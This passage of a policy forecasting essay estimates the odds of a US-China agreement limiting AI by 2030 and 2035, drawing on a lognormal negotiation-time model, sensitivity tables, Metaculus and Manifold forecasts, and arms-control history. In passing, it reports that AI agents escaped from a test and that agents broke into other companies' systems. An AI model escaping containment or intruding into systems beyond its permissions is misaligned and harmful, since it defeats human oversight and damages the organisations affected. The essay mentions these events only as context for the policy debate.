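If autumn 2026 was Guest's risk awareness moment, that leaves about 4¼ years until the end of 2030. Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the middle estimate is as likely as taking half as long. The midpoint of a two-to-eight-year interval is therefore four years.

On a logarithmic scale, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval, eight years, is ln 2 = 0.69 above the four-year midpoint. That distance is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.42. The end of 2030, at 4.25 years, is ln(4.25/4) = 0.06 above the midpoint, or 0.14 standard deviations. About 56 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point. If there is a 40 per cent chance of successful talks, and 56 per cent of successful talks end by then, the chance of an agreement by the end of 2030 is about 22 per cent.

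Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Agreement by end of 2030 | Agreement by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's figures, starting in autumn 2026 | 22% | 39% |
| 20 per cent chance of serious negotiations | 11% | 20% |
| Risk awareness comes one year later | 12% | 38% |
| Risk awareness comes two years later | 3% | 37% |
| Middle estimate of three years instead of four | 32% | 40% |
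| Middle estimate of six years instead of four | 8% | 34% |

The chance of an agreement by 2030 depends most on when talks start, and a two-year delay almost eliminates it. For an agreement by 2035, the starting date hardly matters, and the chance depends almost entirely on whether serious talks happen at all. The reference classes provide evidence only about how long talks take, so the evidence is weakest on whether and when they start, which matters most.

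Guest's 40 per cent also refers to talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. The Baruch Plan negotiations were serious but failed. If a quarter of serious negotiations fail, the 22 per cent falls to about 17 per cent.

### Whether the moment has come

Some evidence suggests that autumn 2026 was a risk awareness moment. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, saw signs of an opening for talks on loss of control over AI. The heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and AI agents had recently escaped from a test.

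The governments' actions suggest the opposite. Guest's definition requires that drastic measures become possible, and he had in mind restrictions costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. ABC News reported that the September summit produced an incident channel and a dialogue but no major breakthroughs. Before the summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement.

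Some supporters of the US-China dialogue do not want it to negotiate limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested agreements that would put some constraints on China's development of AI and modest ones on American systems. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Avoiding such a negotiation may help keep the dialogue going, but it makes an early agreement on limits less likely.

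The talks also differ from the ones Guest thought most promising, in which Washington would agree on a position with its allies before approaching Beijing. The two presidents have instead dealt with each other directly. This removes a step, but it would leave out allies such as Britain that could build advanced AI. Guest doubted that China would accept limits that did not bind those allies.

On balance, leaders seem to have become worried enough by autumn 2026 to talk, but not yet to accept burdensome limits. Halving Guest's 40 per cent is a reasonable way to allow for this, and it gives about 11 per cent by the end of 2030. The survival estimate for a global treaty gives the same number, but it concerns a different agreement, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure.

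### What forecasters expect

Estimates from forecasting platforms are roughly comparable. Since March 2024, Metaculus has asked in *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) when both countries will have signed a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The forecasts have changed little, and the latest fell.

| Date of forecast | Treaty by 2030 | Treaty by 2035 | Treaty by 2040 |
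|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Later in 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not shown |

All three forecasts predate the events of autumn 2026. Guest's figures give a chance of about 12 per cent by the start of 2030 and 38 per cent by the start of 2035. Forecasters on Metaculus were slightly more hopeful than Guest about the near term and much less hopeful about the longer term. A treaty that only monitors development would satisfy the Metaculus question, and should be easier to get than the limits Guest had in mind.

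In 2026 Metaculus also showed a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Guest's figures imply a chance of only about 3 per cent, because his interval makes an agreement in under two years unlikely. Either the forecasters think fast deals are more likely than Guest did, or they expect a loose agreement to count.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23 per cent for a seriously enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. That is nearly as high as the Metaculus figure for any treaty by 2035, including one that only monitors AI, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. The Manifold figure is weaker evidence because few people had traded on the question.

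The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. A government can do this alone, so a country might adopt strict rules years before a treaty exists, as the United States did when it banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

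### Why past rates may mislead

Datasets of treaties leave out failures, so a forecaster who applies their average of about three years to a proposal assumes that it will succeed. The data omit the failed cloning treaty and the many ideas that never reached negotiations. Guest dealt with this by estimating the chance of talks separately, which is the right approach, but he had no data for that estimate. The survival estimate includes failures, but only for risks that became well known.

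The starting date of a negotiation is also hard to pin down. Outlook India says the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe took fifteen years, but that includes a long deadlock in earlier talks. *Lessons from arms control* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says governments escaped that deadlock in the 1980s by writing a new mandate. If the count starts when the new talks opened in March 1989, the treaty took about twenty months. For START, Outlook India gives ten years, while *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement against building superintelligent AI, gives nine.

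Bennett found that governments do much of the work before formal talks start, so a negotiation may be short only because they were well prepared. For AI, a forecaster should count from a specific event, such as a decision to negotiate, and separately estimate how long it will take to reach that event.

Another objection is that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology. Finke contrasts its rapid, exponential growth with ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, and concludes that governments could not follow the Vienna Convention's example of leaving restrictions for later. But fast progress does not make diplomacy equally fast. It could hasten a risk awareness moment by bringing more frightening incidents each year. It could also make a draft obsolete before governments sign it, or give the leading country more to lose by stopping. Four years is a normal length for a negotiation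 but a very long time in AI, which went from ChatGPT to agents that broke into other companies' systems in less than four. A forecast of when a treaty will arrive is therefore little help in judging whether it will arrive in time.

A base rate that averages the 1970s with the 2010s is probably too optimistic for an agreement limiting AI training runs, though not for an incident channel. Limits on training runs would need verification, because a hidden run could give a government that cheated a decisive advantage. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons,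 expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Fear could instead speed up an agreement. VCDNP gives the example of the test ban, which governments finished within months of the Cuban missile crisis after years of deadlock. Guest's interval implies only about a 5 per cent chance of an agreement within two years, which may be too low after a severe scare. But the test-ban negotiators had already been working for four years, and they left out underground tests, the hardest part.

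Urgency also fades. *What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) found that the G20 made decisions rapidly during the 2008 financial crisis, and that cooperation weakened once its members no longer felt they shared an urgent problem. An AI agreement prompted by a scare will therefore probably come in the first year or two, and only if governments already know how to check compliance. Guest thought in 2023 that the most valuable preparation was developing and testing ways to monitor the computing power used for training.
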